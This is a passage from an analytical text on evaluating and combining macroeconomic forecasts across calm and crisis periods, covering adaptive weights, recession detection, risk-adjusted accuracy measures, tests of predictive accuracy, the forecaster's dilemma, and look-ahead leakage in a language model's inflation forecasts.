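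Weights based on a shorter window of past data adapt faster but are noisier. Wang and colleagues warn that weights based on recent data do poorly if the relationship between the models has not changed. In the Chinese study, weights based on the last four quarters beat the plain average of the same models in 2008-2010 (an RMSE of 0.48 against 0.57) and in 2020-22 (1.42 against 1.81), but did worse in the three quarters of 2023 (0.51 against 0.41).

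Rules that use the whole past react even more slowly. The follow-the-leader rule puts all the weight on the model with the smallest total loss so far. If the example begins with 40 calm quarters, A's total is 40 and B's is 80. After three crisis quarters A's total is still lower, at 88 against 92. The rule therefore uses A throughout the crisis, switches to B when it ends, and keeps B for the next eight calm quarters.

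Follow-the-leader nevertheless did well in *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025), which combined neural networks to forecast US GDP growth. It and a smoother variant had clearly lower squared errors than simple averaging or rolling-window weights. The networks were all of one type and differed only in their random starting values and settings, so those that forecast well early on probably continued to do so. The paper's theory likewise assumes that one model is best and that each model's expected loss is constant over time, an assumption that ranking reversals violate.

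Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2014), in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, combined two versions of a structural model of the US economy, one of which includes frictions in financial markets, to forecast output growth and inflation for 1992-2011. The version with frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in tranquil ones. Their method lets the weight on each model drift over time and estimates it from recent forecast performance. The weights moved soon enough to produce better real-time forecasts than equal weights, fixed optimal weights and Bayesian model averaging. However, the pool had only two models, whose strengths had a clear economic reason, and weighting a pool of 40 would be much harder.

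### Switching when the state changes

Instead of waiting for losses to accumulate, a forecaster can tie the choice of model to a state variable, such as an indicator of recession. One version lets the coefficients of a single equation change with the state. *The Aligned Economic Index & The State Switching Model* (2025) forecasts US share returns with

$$y_{t+1}=\beta_0+\delta_0S_t+\beta_1S_tx_t+\gamma_1(1-S_t)x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

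where the state $S_t$ is 1 or 0 and $x_t$ is the predictor, whose effect is $\beta_1$ in one state and $\gamma_1$ in the other.

The same idea applies to choosing between models A and B. If the probability of a crisis next quarter is $p$, the expected loss is $1+15p$ for A and $2+2p$ for B, so B has the lower expected loss when $p$ exceeds 1/13, or about 8%. The threshold is low because a false alarm adds only 1 to the loss in a quarter, while a missed crisis adds 12. In a four-quarter crisis, switching from A to B immediately reduces the total loss by 48, and switching two quarters late reduces it by 24.

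In practice, however, the official dates of US recessions come too late. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, calculates that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that sets the dates announces recessions an average of 6.3 months after they start. It did not announce the recession that began in January 2008 until December of that year.

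Statistical models did no better in that recession. Michaillat quotes Hamilton's 2011 review of their real-time record. A model based on the yield curve put the probability of a recession at 50% in April 2007 and at 0.1% in August 2008, when the recession was in its eighth month. Two regime-switching models, which assume that the economy moves between two states and estimate the probability of each, signalled a recession in January 2009, after the official announcement. Hamilton says such failures occur because early data can look very different after revision and because a model that classifies past recessions well may not identify the next one.

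Michaillat's own method avoids GDP and uses the unemployment and vacancy rates, which are hardly revised. An algorithm filters and combines the two series in 95,832 ways and keeps the 1,028 rules that identify every recession since 1929 without a false alarm. To choose among these rules, it tests how well different selection methods would have worked on later recessions. Each rule has a lower threshold, at which the recession probability rises above zero, and an upper one, at which it reaches 100%.

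Using only earlier data for each of the six recessions since 1978, the algorithm gave a first warning on average about a month after the recession began, 5.2 months before the NBER's announcement. It signalled a recession with certainty 4.8 months after the start. It gave one false alarm, during the labour-market slowdown of 2023-24. Michaillat acknowledges having seen the full history before designing the method, so it could perform worse in the next few recessions.

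A warning that comes one to five months into a recession is useful for forecasts of the next quarter or two, but not for forecasts a year ahead. Forecasters had to make two thirds of their 12-month forecasts for the 2008-09 recession before it began. A recession signal also does not identify the best model. A forecaster who learned from China's experience in 2008-2010 would have switched to boosted trees in 2020, when kernel ridge regression was the better choice.

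More detailed data may make recessions easier to recognise. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (2026) shows that aggregating many series weakens the signal of a change in state. Its models use 94 US series directly, give recession probabilities close to 0 or 1, and detect every official recession from 1972 to 2024. But classifying the months of past recessions is easier than recognising a new one, so this record is not directly comparable with Michaillat's.

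Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, instead forecast recessions 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They replace each of about 120 monthly indicators with a flag that is 1 when the series is unusually weak by its own past standards and 0 otherwise. The cut-offs come from recessions before 1990, and the forecasts start in that year. The flags gave better forecasts than the original values at every horizon, with the largest gains around the start of recessions. With the flags, boosted trees added little to a simple logistic regression, probably because a flag is already a tree with a single split. The flags don't record the size of a fall, which is no drawback here because the target is whether a recession occurs, not how deep it is.

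### How dependable each model's gains are

If neither weights nor signals can be relied on to arrive in time, a forecaster may prefer a model that rarely fails badly to one with the best average. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, measures this with tools that investors use to judge funds. The gain of a model in quarter $t$ is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss:

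$$r_t=L_t^{\text{benchmark}}-L_t^{\text{model}}$$

The benchmark is an autoregression with four lags and the loss is the squared error. The average gain $\bar r$ is the usual measure of accuracy. Dividing it by the size of the losing quarters gives the Sortino ratio:

$$\text{Sortino}=\frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t\min(r_t,0)^2}}$$

The maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the running total of gains from an earlier peak. Two invented models with the same average gain show the difference:

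| | Gains in four quarters | Average gain | Sortino ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2, 2, 2, -2 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Model Q | 6, 1, 1, -4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The edge ratio compares a model with its best rival in each quarter instead of with a fixed benchmark. It adds up the margins by which the model beat its best rival, divides that total by the sum of the margins by which it fell short, and multiplies the result by the number of rivals. A value of 1 means no special advantage. A model that finishes second every quarter scores 0, however accurate it is. Adding or removing a rival can change every model's score.

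The test covers forecasts of US GDP growth, unemployment, consumer-price inflation and housing starts one, two and four quarters ahead. Goulet Coulombe re-estimates the models every two years on an expanding window of data that starts in 1961. The first test window runs from 2007Q2 to 2019Q4, and he leaves out 2020. The second runs from 2021Q1 to 2024Q2 according to the text, but in the tables it ends in 2025Q1 and, for GDP and unemployment, starts in 2022.

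These are results for the first window. The average gain is a percentage of the autoregression's mean squared error, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is represented by its median forecast:

| | GDP, 1 quarter: average gain | Sortino | Edge | Unemployment, 4 quarters: average gain | Sortino | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 29% | 2.85 | 0.02 | -69% | -0.56 | 0.75 |
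| Neural network | 21% | 1.09 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| TabPFN | 20% | 1.18 | 0.12 | 48% | 6.14 | 4.45 |
| SPF | 19% | 1.80 | 0.08 | 16% | 2.16 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 13% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 20% | 4.82 | 0.01 |
| Factor model | -1% | -0.02 | 0.85 | -15% | -0.39 | 0.07 |

For GDP, the neural network has a slightly larger average gain than the survey but a much lower Sortino ratio, because it did worse against the autoregression in its bad quarters than the survey did. For unemployment, the random forest and the neural network have similar average gains, but the forest's Sortino ratio is more than nine times as high. The factor model has no average gain for GDP but a high edge ratio, because it was occasionally far more accurate than every other forecast. It could be useful in a combination, though not alone.

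Kernel ridge regression has the highest average gain and Sortino ratio for GDP but is the worst model for unemployment. The ranking also depends on the loss function. With absolute errors, ridge regression has the best Sortino ratio for GDP one quarter ahead (1.25, against 0.88 for kernel ridge regression and 0.76 for the survey).

The published Sortino ratios appear to be annualised, since some would otherwise be incompatible with other statistics in the same tables. Annualising doubles the ratios but does not change their order. The drawdowns seem to mix two units (0.11 for the kernel model and 13.63 for the factor model), so only their rough size is informative.

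The first window also combines a deep recession with ten years of recovery, and the study does not separate them. A model's average gain could therefore come from a few quarters of 2008-09. The neural network's RMSE for GDP was 11% below the autoregression's, but its mean absolute error was only 4% below, which suggests that much of its gain came from reducing a few large errors. The second window has only 13 to 17 quarters, and Goulet Coulombe describes its ratios as suggestive.

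Two of the model types are Goulet Coulombe's own. One is the hybrid of boosted trees and linear steps, which lost its lead for unemployment after the pandemic. The other is the "hemisphere" neural network, which has separate blocks for inflation expectations, economic slack and commodity prices. For inflation one quarter ahead, the network's average gain in the first window was 22%, close to the survey's 25%, and its Sortino ratio was higher (2.00 against 1.21).

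According to the text, the hemisphere network was the only model that still beat the autoregression on inflation after 2021, but the table shows a gain of 12% for kernel ridge regression and 7% for the network. Kernel ridge regression also led at two and four quarters, with gains of 51% and 42%. The autoregression was a demanding benchmark in those years because its training data included the persistent inflation of the 1970s.

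The same measures can also compare models across many forecasting problems instead of over time. Goulet Coulombe found that models ranked in broadly the same order by average accuracy as by reliability on 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. The difference between the two seems to matter most when a model's failures cluster in a few periods, as they do in macroeconomic forecasting.

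### A model trained on artificial tables

TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets. It takes the whole table of past data as input and produces forecasts in a single pass, with no separate fitting to the series. Since its training data are artificial, it cannot have memorised the 2008 crisis or the pandemic, a concern with other pretrained models. The table compares its average gains with the survey's, in per cent, at one, two and four quarters ahead:

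| | SPF, 2007-19 | TabPFN, 2007-19 | SPF, after the pandemic | TabPFN, after the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 19, 13, 14 | 20, 3, 16 | -45, -73, 43 | -3, -14, 71 |
| Unemployment | -14, 13, 16 | 29, 25, 48 | -31, 16, 76 | 18, -31, 40 |
| Inflation | 25, 42, 36 | -5, 10, -26 | -154, -67, 0 | -24, 17, 8 |
| Housing starts | -4, -6, -8 | -6, -5, 4 | 30, 2, -31 | -19, 7, -23 |

TabPFN was clearly better for unemployment before the pandemic and clearly worse for inflation. Its results after the pandemic vary a lot from one horizon to the next, as expected with so few quarters. It had no large failure in either window, even though no one adapted it to economic data. But the windows leave out 2020, the hardest test for a model with no comparable shock in its data.

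### What professional forecasters add

*Forecast Combinations* (Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann, 2010) found that the simple average of survey forecasts beat the best model-based forecasts for most macroeconomic variables and horizons. Goulet Coulombe concludes that the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is hard to beat because it rarely fails badly, not because it is the most accurate. The results for GDP in 2007-19 fit this conclusion. Four quarters ahead, the SPF's average gain was slightly below TabPFN's, but its Sortino ratio was higher, at 1.97 against 1.28. Its edge ratio of 1.10 suggests that professionals knew something the models did not capture.

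That conclusion does not hold for inflation after 2021. One quarter ahead, the survey's squared error was more than two and a half times the autoregression's, the worst result of any method. Beating an autoregression is also a modest achievement at longer horizons, where the survey's growth forecasts had no explanatory power in Nyman and Ormerod's test.

Part of the survey's reliability may come from averaging rather than judgement. Its median combines the forecasts of dozens of people who use different models and data, so many of their individual errors cancel. Goulet Coulombe compares this median only with single models, and the median of the ten statistical forecasts would have been a fairer benchmark. When professionals all make the same mistake, as they did about inflation in 2021, taking the median does not remove it, just as averaging models does not remove an error they share.

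Judgement helps when forecasters know the cause of a shock and its effect is direct, as was the case for the Chinese economists during the lockdowns of 2020-22.

People do worse when the main question is how long a disturbance will last, as the OECD's forecasters did during the euro area's debt crisis. For such questions, a model's forecast is a useful check on judgement, as long as the model's errors do not come from the same assumption about duration.

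## How to compare forecasters when the economy changes state

If one model is more accurate in calm quarters and another in crises, a test of their average accuracy can show no difference, even when the gap is large in both periods. Newer tests can detect differences that depend on the date or economic conditions, but most test periods contain only one or two crises. Scoring forecasts only in crises can make a bad forecaster look good, and so can using data that nobody had at the time.

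### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995, uses the loss differential $d_t$, here model A's loss minus model B's for the same date. It divides the average differential by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $h$ is the horizon, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differential and $\hat\gamma_j$ is its covariance with its own value $j$ periods earlier. If the models are equally accurate on average, the statistic lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The covariances matter because even ideal forecasts have errors that are correlated up to $h-1$ periods apart, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). For example, two year-ahead forecasts made one quarter apart cover three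 of the same quarters.

Goulet Coulombe points out that when the gains are not serially correlated, the statistic is $\sqrt n$ times a ratio that investors use, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. Positive serial covariances lower the statistic, so a model whose gains and losses come in long runs needs a larger average gain to reach significance. The test is a special case, with two models, one series and one horizon, of the regressions that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ran on US forecasts.

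Take models A and B from the example of adaptive weights. A loses 1 a quarter in calm times and 16 in a crisis, and B loses 2 and 4. The test covers 40 quarters, of which four in a row are a crisis, so the differential is -1 in 36 quarters and +12 in four. Its average is 0.3 in favour of B and its variance is 15.2. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the statistic is

$$\frac{\sqrt{40}\times 0.3}{\sqrt{15.2}}=0.49$$

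For forecasts four quarters ahead with the same losses, the formula includes three covariances and the statistic falls to 0.26. Neither value is close to significance, although A was better in all 36 calm quarters and B was far better in all four crisis quarters. The test result is correct for the average difference in loss, which is close to zero, but a forecaster who can change models needs to know when each one is better.

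Serial correlation can also be strong one quarter ahead, where the formula includes no covariances. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) compares inflation forecasts from a one-lag autoregression with a rolling average and a constant forecast of 2%. It reports that the rolling average's one-quarter-ahead errors have a correlation of 0.91 with the previous quarter's errors and 0.49 with those of a year earlier. Given the correlations at the first four lags, the average of 60 quarterly errors is only about as precise as the average of nine independent errors. The losses of the rolling average and the constant forecast are also persistent at every horizon. A test that ignored this persistence would count one long run of misses as many separate pieces of evidence.

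### Testing whether the better model was predictable

In 2006 Giacomini and White proposed a test of a stricter hypothesis, that nothing known at the time of the forecast helps to predict the differential:

$$E[d_{t+h}\mid \text{information at } t]=0$$

To apply it, a researcher chooses an indicator $s_t$ that was available when the forecast was made and forms two series, $d_{t+h}$ and $s_t d_{t+h}$. If the hypothesis holds, both average zero. With $z_t$ for the pair and $\bar z$ for its average, the statistic is

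$$W=n\,\bar z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar z$$

For one-step forecasts, $\hat\Omega$ is the average of $z_t z_t'$. For longer horizons, it again includes covariances. With two series, $W$ exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time if the hypothesis is true. A closely related method is to regress the differential on the indicator, $d_{t+h}=a+b\,s_t+e_{t+h}$, and test whether $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

Suppose that a credit-stress warning was on for five of the 40 forecasts above. It missed the first crisis quarter, caught the other three and gave two false alarms:

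| | Forecasts | Crisis quarters among them | Average differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on | 5 | 3 | +6.80 |
| Warning off | 35 | 1 | -0.63 |

The statistic is 5.4, with a p-value of 0.07, compared with 0.63 for the Diebold-Mariano test. The regression also gives a rule of using B when the warning is on and A when it is off. Over the 40 quarters, the total loss is 100 for A, 88 for B and 66 for the rule. The rule's loss is too optimistic because the rule comes from the same quarters on which it is scored.

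The test result depends on the indicator used. A rejection shows that this indicator would have helped, but a failure to reject does not rule out that others would have. The gap between the two models' forecasts is also a valid indicator, because the forecaster knows it before the outcome.

The test assumes that the models are re-estimated on a limited window of data. With an expanding window, a small model and a larger one that contains it can converge to the same forecast, which shrinks the differential towards zero. Most of the studies discussed so far use expanding windows, so the test's p-values are only approximate for them. Because the test compares whole forecasting methods, including the window length and the way settings are chosen, a simple model that is slightly wrong but stable can beat a correct model that is hard to estimate.

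### Following the differential through time

The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi published in 2010, needs neither an indicator nor crisis dates. It computes the average differential in a rolling window of $m$ quarters and scales it by the variability over the whole test:

$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1}d_j$$

The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at every date. The researcher plots $F_t$ and rejects the hypothesis if it ever crosses a critical value. When the window covers three tenths of the test period, that value is about 3.0 rather than the usual 1.96, because the largest of many window averages is often large by chance.

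With a window of 12 quarters, the statistic in the example is -0.89 in calm windows and 2.96 in windows that contain the whole crisis, just short of the critical value. If $\hat\sigma$ includes the three covariances, the peak falls to 1.55. The plot shows when B was better, but one crisis of four quarters is not enough for a clear rejection. With a window of four quarters, the peak would be 6.2, well above the critical value for short windows, but the approximation behind that value is poor with so few observations. Choosing the window length to match a known crisis also uses hindsight.

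Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan published a test in 2023 that links the differential to a state variable without fixing in advance where one state ends and the other begins:

$$d_{t+h}=a\,\mathbf 1\{s_t\le c\}+b\,\mathbf 1\{s_t>c\}+e_{t+h}$$

The threshold $c$ is unknown, so the researcher computes the statistic for each possible value and keeps the largest. With 40 quarters of data and at least six on each side of the threshold, there are 29 possible thresholds. After this search, the test would reject too often with ordinary critical values, so it uses higher ones. A second version of the test lets accuracy change gradually around the threshold.

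When the change in accuracy depends on the chosen variable, this test is more likely to detect it than tests that only allow for change over time. The term spread forecast the return on US shares above the interest rate no better than the benchmark on average, but significantly better when GDP growth was low. Vacancy postings and new orders for durable goods improved forecasts of US industrial production when credit was tight. Tight credit is also one of the conditions in which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found larger gains from nonlinear models.

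In a 2021 review of forecasting in unstable conditions, Rossi recommends measuring accuracy locally rather than averaging it over the whole test period. She also warns against testing for breaks in a model's coefficients instead, because breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in relative accuracy. For example, suppose that a one-point rise in a credit spread always lowers growth by one point, and that estimating this effect adds 0.1 to the mean squared error. In a decade when the spread's standard deviation is 0.2, using the spread removes only 0.04 from the mean squared error, so the model without it is better. When the standard deviation is 2, using the spread removes 4, so the ranking reverses although no coefficient has changed.

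### Comparing many models at once

Each of these tests compares two forecasts, but a typical study compares dozens. Suppose 45 models are exactly as accurate as a benchmark and the 45 tests are independent. The chance that at least one difference is significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{45}$, or about 90%. Real forecasts are correlated, which makes the chance smaller.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason published in 2011, starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects, the procedure drops the least accurate model and tests the rest, repeating until the test no longer rejects. At a 90% confidence level, the remaining set has at least a 90% probability of containing the best model in large samples.

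For 19 models and twelve crisis quarters, a model confidence set would probably contain most of the models. That is more informative than a ranking from first to nineteenth because it shows how little the data can distinguish between them. But the set is usually based on average losses, as the Diebold-Mariano test is, so a set computed over the full test period can still hide a reversal between calm and crisis periods.

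### Why scoring only the disasters misleads

It seems natural to judge crisis forecasts by their accuracy in crises alone. Lerch and colleagues show why this fails. In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable one. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts exactly that. The extremist also knows it but always adds 2.5. A third forecaster knows nothing and always forecasts the long-run average of zero. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the extreme cases are the highest 5%:

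| | MAE, all cases | MAE, extreme cases | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts zero | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall, but they have the smallest errors when the outcome is extreme. This happens because extreme outcomes usually come from a large unpredictable part. The predictable part accounts for only a third of the variance, so when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

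When forecasters are scored only on periods when an extreme outcome occurred, their best strategy is to forecast as though one were certain. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the incentive through someone who predicts a financial crisis every year, attracts little notice while the economy does well, and gains interviews and contracts when a crisis comes.

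The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part of the outcome is large, the perfect forecaster also has the smallest errors in the extreme cases. The dilemma therefore matters less for estimates of the current quarter from nearly complete indicators, as in the Chinese study, than for forecasts a year ahead.

It also affects real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of quarterly US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two of them are autoregressions, one with fixed coefficients and one whose coefficients and shock sizes change over time. Each model forecasts a whole distribution, and the score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

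$$\text{CRPS}=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that growth will be at most $z$, and the indicator is 1 if the outcome $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single number, the score equals the absolute error. These are the scores for GDP growth:

| | Fixed, 1 quarter | Changing, 1 quarter | Fixed, 4 quarters | Changing, 4 quarters |
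|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 0.330 | 0.292 | 0.359 | 0.329 |
| Only quarters with growth below 0.1% | 0.654 | 0.659 | 0.870 | 0.970 |
| All quarters, weight on growth below 0.1% | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.062 |

The fixed autoregression appears to be better in the second row, which uses about a tenth of the quarters. For inflation, selecting quarters in the same way made all four models look less accurate for the current quarter than for a year ahead, which is implausible.

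The last row shows a remedy. It multiplies the term inside the integral by a weight that is 1 for values of $z$ up to 0.1% and 0 above, so the score covers only the forecast probabilities of low growth, but in every quarter. False alarms therefore count. For example, suppose that a recession occurs in 12% of quarters, and that one forecaster always gives it a probability of 90% and another always 12%. If the score is the squared gap between the probability and what happened, the first forecaster does better in recessions, with 0.01 against 0.77, but worse over all quarters, with 0.71 against 0.11.

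The weighted score still needs some extreme outcomes in the sample. In simulations with 100 observations, it often favoured the wrong model when the threshold was very far out. If no outcome falls beyond the threshold, the forecast that gives such an outcome a lower probability scores better, whether or not that probability is right. In the US data, differences between models were generally less significant under the weighted score than under the ordinary one.

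### Four ways to divide the test period

Tichy proposes grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. If forecasts are reliable, outcomes should average 2 over all the cases in which the forecast was 2. In the simulation, outcomes average exactly 2 after the perfect forecaster's forecasts of 2, but -0.5 after the extremist's. Even the best forecaster fails the reverse check, which is whether forecasts average 2 when the outcome was 2. In Tichy's supermarket example, a reliable forecast of average daily sales is always above zero, so it was too high for every product that sold nothing that day.

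The four ways of dividing a test answer different questions:

| Basis of the split | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, such as growth below 0.1% | In which quarters each model's losses arose | Favours pessimistic forecasts in bad quarters |
| Recessions that a committee dated later | The same, for dates that many studies share | Partly a split by outcome, and the dates come too late to guide the choice of model |
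| An indicator known when the forecast was made | Whether a forecaster could have chosen the better model | Misses shocks that no indicator announced |
| The forecast itself | Whether a model's warnings are reliable | Few cases if the model rarely forecasts a slump |

A split by outcome or by recession is useful for showing where a model's full-sample score comes from, if the study reports both parts. For example, the linear factor model's good result for US recessions one month ahead may partly reflect a tendency to forecast large falls, and its weaker result in other months shows the accuracy lost through that tendency.

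Splitting forecasts by an indicator known when they are made, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did with uncertainty and credit conditions, gives forecasters results they can act on. But this method puts forecasts made just before an unexpected shock in the calm group. Those made in late 2019 for the next quarter, for example, count as calm under any economic indicator available then.

### One crisis is close to one observation

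Twelve crisis quarters contain much less information than twelve independent quarters. If the correlation between one quarter's loss differential and the next is $\rho$ and fades geometrically, $n$ quarters are worth about

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.7$, twelve quarters are worth about two. The quarters also share a cause. Twelve quarters of the global financial crisis can establish which model was better in that crisis, but not which will be better in the next.

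If each recession counts as one observation, the US test for 1980-2017 has five. If two models were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all five is $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 6%. So even if one model won in every recession, the result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Small samples also make the Diebold-Mariano test reject too often. A correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold from 1997 multiplies the statistic by

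$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares it with a Student t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal. For twelve quarters and forecasts four quarters ahead, the factor is 0.71.

A simpler check is to leave out one crisis quarter at a time. In the 40-quarter example, B's total advantage is 12, the same as its gain in each of the four crisis quarters, so leaving out any one of them makes the two models tie. The break-even share of crisis quarters, calculated earlier for China, also measures how sensitive the ranking is to their number.

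Two recent studies show how little can remain after a split. Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, use neural networks to rank US shares by expected return. One type of network has shortcuts that pass a layer's input on unchanged, and the other does not. Each month, a portfolio buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bets against the lowest tenth. The test covers 443 months from February 1987 to December 2023, of which 36 were in recession. These are the differences in average monthly return between the two types, in percentage points:

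| Period | Months | Advantage of networks with shortcuts | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five expansions | 407 | 0.42 to 2.89 | Four of five significant at 5% |
| Recession of 1990-91 | 8 | 4.37 | Too short to test |
| Recession of 2001 | 8 | 3.71 | Too short to test |
| Recession of 2008-09 | 18 | 1.17 | Not significant |
| Recession of 2020 | 2 | Negative | Too short to test |

The two largest monthly advantages are in recessions of eight months, but Peng and Wang, sensibly, do not report significance for periods of 12 months or less. An advantage of only 0.42 points in the expansion of 2009-20 is significant because it is an average over 128 months. The advantage of 1.17 points over 18 months in 2008-09 was not significant, though it would have been if monthly returns had been as steady as in that expansion. This suggests that the gap between the networks varied more from month to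 month in the recession. In March and April 2020 both types of network lost money.

The other study forecasts the risk of a slump. Isler (2025), in *Words Matter*, measures how the tone of US companies' financial filings changes from one year to the next and uses it to forecast the 5% quantile of GDP growth one quarter ahead. This is a growth rate that outcomes should fall below only 5% of the time. The benchmark uses a weekly index of financial conditions. The score is the quantile loss that Chi and colleagues used for unemployment:

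| | Filings | Financial index | Reduction in loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test quarters | 0.889 | 1.296 | 31% | 0.077 |
| Recession quarters | 12.996 | 14.735 | 12% | 0.251 |

The advantage shrinks in recessions and is no longer significant at any usual level. Isler mentions the recessions of 2001, 2008-09 and 2020, but the test almost certainly leaves out the first two. The filings start in 1994, the tone measure needs a filing from the year before and each forecast uses 80 quarters of data, so the first test quarter would be in 2015. That leaves 40 quarters, two of them in recession, both in 2020. The p-values fit these counts. With two observations, the reported statistic of -0.992 has a one-sided p-value of 0.251.

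If so, the table also gives the result for the other 38 quarters. The average loss in those quarters was 57% lower for the filings than for the index (about 0.25 against 0.59). Nearly four fifths of the total advantage therefore came from outside recessions, when a high loss can mean that the model's worst case was far too bleak. The filings may still be a useful indicator, but the test provides almost no evidence that they forecast recessions better. The p-value of 0.077 is also one-sided; a two-sided test would give about 0.15.

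### Revised data and choices made afterwards

A backtest can give models information that forecasters did not have at the time, most often through revised data. Official figures often change most around turning points, as they did for US growth in 2008. A model with dozens of revised indicators benefits more from the revisions than an autoregression that uses only the target's own past, so revised data can change the ranking as well as the size of the errors. Share prices and interest rates are rarely revised, so models that rely on them are less affected.

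Lerch and colleagues avoid the problem by using an archive of past data sets at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. For each quarter, they estimate the models on the data as published at that time, which end one quarter earlier. They score the forecasts against the second published estimate, not today's figure. Real-time data also have drawbacks. When the statistical office revised its whole GDP series in 1992 and 1996, the models with constant shock sizes produced much wider forecast ranges. The indicator that defines the state of the economy should also be the version published at the time, because today's version may show stress in a month when the earlier one did not.

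Choices made after the event are harder to detect. A researcher who already knows that 2008 was a credit crisis will tend to include credit indicators, and one who has seen the errors can move a crisis date by a quarter. Isler tried windows of 40, 60, 80 and 100 quarters and used whichever worked best on the test data. The reduction in loss relative to the index was also larger for the most heavily filtered filings (31%) than for all filings (20%). Isler found an advantage in all five versions of the filings, which is reassuring, but the main result is the best of several.

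Peng and Wang planned 74 combinations of network width and depth in advance and reported averages over groups of them, which is better than reporting only the best one. For each combination, they also averaged ten networks with different random starting values, so no result depends on one lucky start.

### Pretrained models that have read about the crisis

A language model trained on text from after 2008 contains information about how the financial crisis ended, and prompting it to answer as if it were 2007 does not remove that information. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper co-written by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, measures how much this information affects inflation forecasts.

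They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model announced in November 2023, for US inflation in the current month and the next twelve. From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025 they repeated the request every hour, so no answer could contain the outcome. For January 2019 to April 2024 they sent the requests afterwards, gave the model a past date and told it to use nothing published later. The benchmark is the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimate of current inflation. These are the results for the current month:

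| | January 2019 - April 2023, before the knowledge cutoff | May 2023 - April 2024, after the cutoff | May 2024 - June 2025, in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Mean squared error, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Wrong direction of change, GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Wrong direction of change, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

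The language model's squared error was lowest in real time, but this is weak evidence that it had improved, because inflation was much calmer by then and the benchmark's error fell far more. The ratio of the two errors is also an imperfect measure, because it becomes large when the benchmark is almost exactly right. The difference between them was smaller in real time (0.07) than before the cutoff (0.12). There is clearer evidence of a decline in the model's forecasts of the direction of change, which were wrong in about a quarter of months before the cutoff and in more than half afterwards, although the later periods have only 12 and 13 changes.

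The clearest sign of a leak is in the requests dated May 2021, which asked for inflation in May 2022. In 17.5% of the answers, the forecast was 8.6%, close to the outcome of 8.5%, although inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. Before the cutoff, the year-ahead forecasts rose and fell with the economy, but afterwards they stayed almost the same from month to month. Giving the model internet search results made its forecasts move more, but not reliably closer to the outcome.

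GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its error rates don't show what current models can do. But the leak comes from the design of the test, and a newer model that has memorized more of its training data would benefit from it even more.

Some researchers check for leaks by asking a model about famous events after the supposed date, such as an election result or the pandemic. Alam and colleagues consider this a weak check, because a model can recognise and exclude a famous event more easily than a single inflation figure. A model's knowledge cutoff is not always clear. OpenAI gave April 2023 as the cutoff when it announced GPT-4 Turbo, but its documentation later listed December 2023.

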